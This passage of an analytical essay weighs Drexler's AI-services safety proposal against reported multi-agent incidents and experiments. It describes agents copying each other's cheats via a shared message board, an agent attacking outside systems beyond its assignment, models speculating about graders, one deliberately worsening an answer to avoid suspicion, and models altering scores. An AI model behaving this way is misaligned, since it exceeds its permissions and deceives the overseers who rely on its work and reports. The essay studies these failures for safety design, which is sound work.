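Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment but that its peers were doing it, and decided to continue. This resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much the group influenced its members. Agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat,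 so the messages may have encouraged misbehaviour that had already begun. The foundation knew of no agent that tried to report the group or stop it.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, and some of the newest rarely do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from several other companies had rates of 10% or more. A general model can therefore cheat much less often than its competitors without having its abilities narrowed.

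Even a low rate matters for an agent that has many opportunities. If an agent cheats with probability r each time, independently, the chance that it cheats at least once in n opportunities is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With 20 opportunities, the chance of at least one cheat is about 15% at a rate of 0.8% and 57% at a rate of 4.1%. The same formula applies to 20 agents with one opportunity each, though in a team the first cheat may lead to others. How readily a model copies a cheat is separate from how often it starts one. In 84 of Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

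Broad training can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, using realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating and similar problems. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. These results are some evidence for what Drexler told Shah in 2019, that a shared component could carry its good behaviour into new contexts. Developers would lose part of this advantage of sharing one model if they trained every service separately.

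### Whether the checkers are different enough

In his report, Drexler called diversity among AI systems "essential to providing independent checks". Language models can make the same mistakes if they inherit a flaw from a common base model or from similar training, which was the danger in Barnett's forecast of a few dominant models. They can also do so if they read one another's work, since even agents that began with different opinions can end up with the same wrong one.

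Buying models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the first problem. Højmark and colleagues cite examples of reasoning about graders in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning of early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 included speculation about what a grader would check, and a Claude Mythos model deliberately made an answer worse because a perfect score might look suspicious. If a planner and its critic both learned to aim for a grader's approval, both may rely on the same superficial signs of quality. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with two companies' models had also shown that less correlated answers don't necessarily make a vote much more accurate.

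Models do differ in how readily they copy cheats. In Vaid's tests, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and the one Anthropic model did not. But Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A designer who wants independent critics would have to test the specific versions together on the specific kind of task, and test again whenever a company updated its model.

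METR faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. People could not read all the records in the time available, so the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected any. Using a critic from another company would at least have avoided having a model examine its own conduct.

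Developers are also training models to cooperate more closely. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Redwood Research hypothesizes that such training may teach agents a general habit of complying with and copying their peers, even when the peers are misbehaving. This training is nearly the reverse of what Drexler recommended, which was to give some systems the job of opposing others.

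Drexler listed conditions that make collusion harder. The three groups of agents satisfied only one of them.

| Condition that hinders collusion | Vaid's networks | Google DeepMind's agents | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | 256 in each network | 100 | About 1,200 |
| Different kinds of system | Copies of one model | Copies of one model | Models from one company |
| One dissenter can make the scheme fail | No | No, dissenters had no power to reject proofs | No known dissenter |
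| Agents can't observe one another | Each saw six neighbours' work | Shared library and messages | Shared message board |

The table suggests that having more agents offers little protection by itself, and may do harm when each added agent could find a trick that all the others can copy. Drexler's analysis also has a gap, because it considers systems that agree on a deception and must all keep to it. Agents can copy a trick without any agreement, and one that cheats on its own problem succeeds whether or not the others are honest.

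### The case for Drexler and the case against

A defender of Drexler can say that none of these developers followed his advice. They trained general models on many kinds of task, ran many copies at once, and let the copies read one another's work. He had also warned that interacting services might together behave like an agent that nobody designed, and a group whose members accept failure for the common benefit looks much like such an agent. The agents cheated to complete assignments or pass tests, and the evidence does not show that they had a lasting goal of their own, which was the main danger in the picture Drexler opposed.

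Some of the people who know the evidence best are less reassured by this. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to Mother Jones. An agent with a temporary goal can still do great harm while pursuing it, and a large group of agents can pursue the same one together.

A critic can add that commercial pressures favored these designs. Drexler thought developers already had practical reasons to adopt his safeguards. But their practical reasons to reuse one good model, let agents share what they learned and train them to work as a team often prevailed. Dividing the work among agents then allowed ways of cheating to spread, and the expected checks were missing or lacked enforcement power.

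The defence is sound for the 2019 design, because these systems were not a test of it. It is harder to reconcile with the broader definition of a service that Drexler has used since 2023, which covers many of the agents that cheated. The failures count against his hope that ordinary commercial development would provide most of what his recommendation requires, but they don't refute the recommendation itself, which always called for more than a division into roles, including independent critics and limits on information.

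### What is known about narrow services

The defence would be stronger with evidence that separately trained, narrow systems behave better. Some narrow systems learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often pursue unintended goals outside their training conditions. To study this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 100 training sequences, each with one or more tasks, and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

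Unlike OpenAI's agents, these narrow systems were unreliable at their tasks but had no ability to leave them. The game program could only move around its game, and the worst the diagnostic system could do was give a wrong diagnosis. This supports Drexler's claim about bounds, but most of the protection comes from the systems' weakness, and Ngo had already accepted that weak services are fairly easy to keep safe.

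Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments on the narrow training of general models. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated freely on tasks that seemed likely to be graded, but otherwise behaved about as well as the ordinary model. When the researchers presented a harmful request as a graded task, it complied.

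The contrast between the two results is hard to explain, and it matters for anyone who builds services by adapting a general model. A company might train a model only to write code and find that its behaviour has changed when it answers customers. Or the change might stay hidden until a customer's request resembles a test. The narrow extra training does not limit what the model knows or can do in either case. Keeping the training environment narrow does not protect against flaws in it either. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training scenarios, and models learned to exploit the flaw in all of them, for instance by changing a score directly.

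A specialist trained from the start on narrow data might never form a concept of a grader, and then it couldn't seek a grader's approval. This protection would be weaker for the services Drexler found most interesting. His ideal translator, for example, would know so much about the world that it would probably know what graders are.

None of these studies compares such specialists with a general model of similar ability on the same task. *Physics of RL* proposes part of the necessary experiment, training language models on single environments and on larger sets to see where reward-seeking comes to dominate. Researchers could hold total computation fixed, measure G for models trained on 1, 10 and 100 environments, and add a specialist trained from scratch. If varied training causes the problem, G should rise with the number of environments. If G is just as high after training on one, the cause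 more likely lies in the general model that all but the specialist started from.
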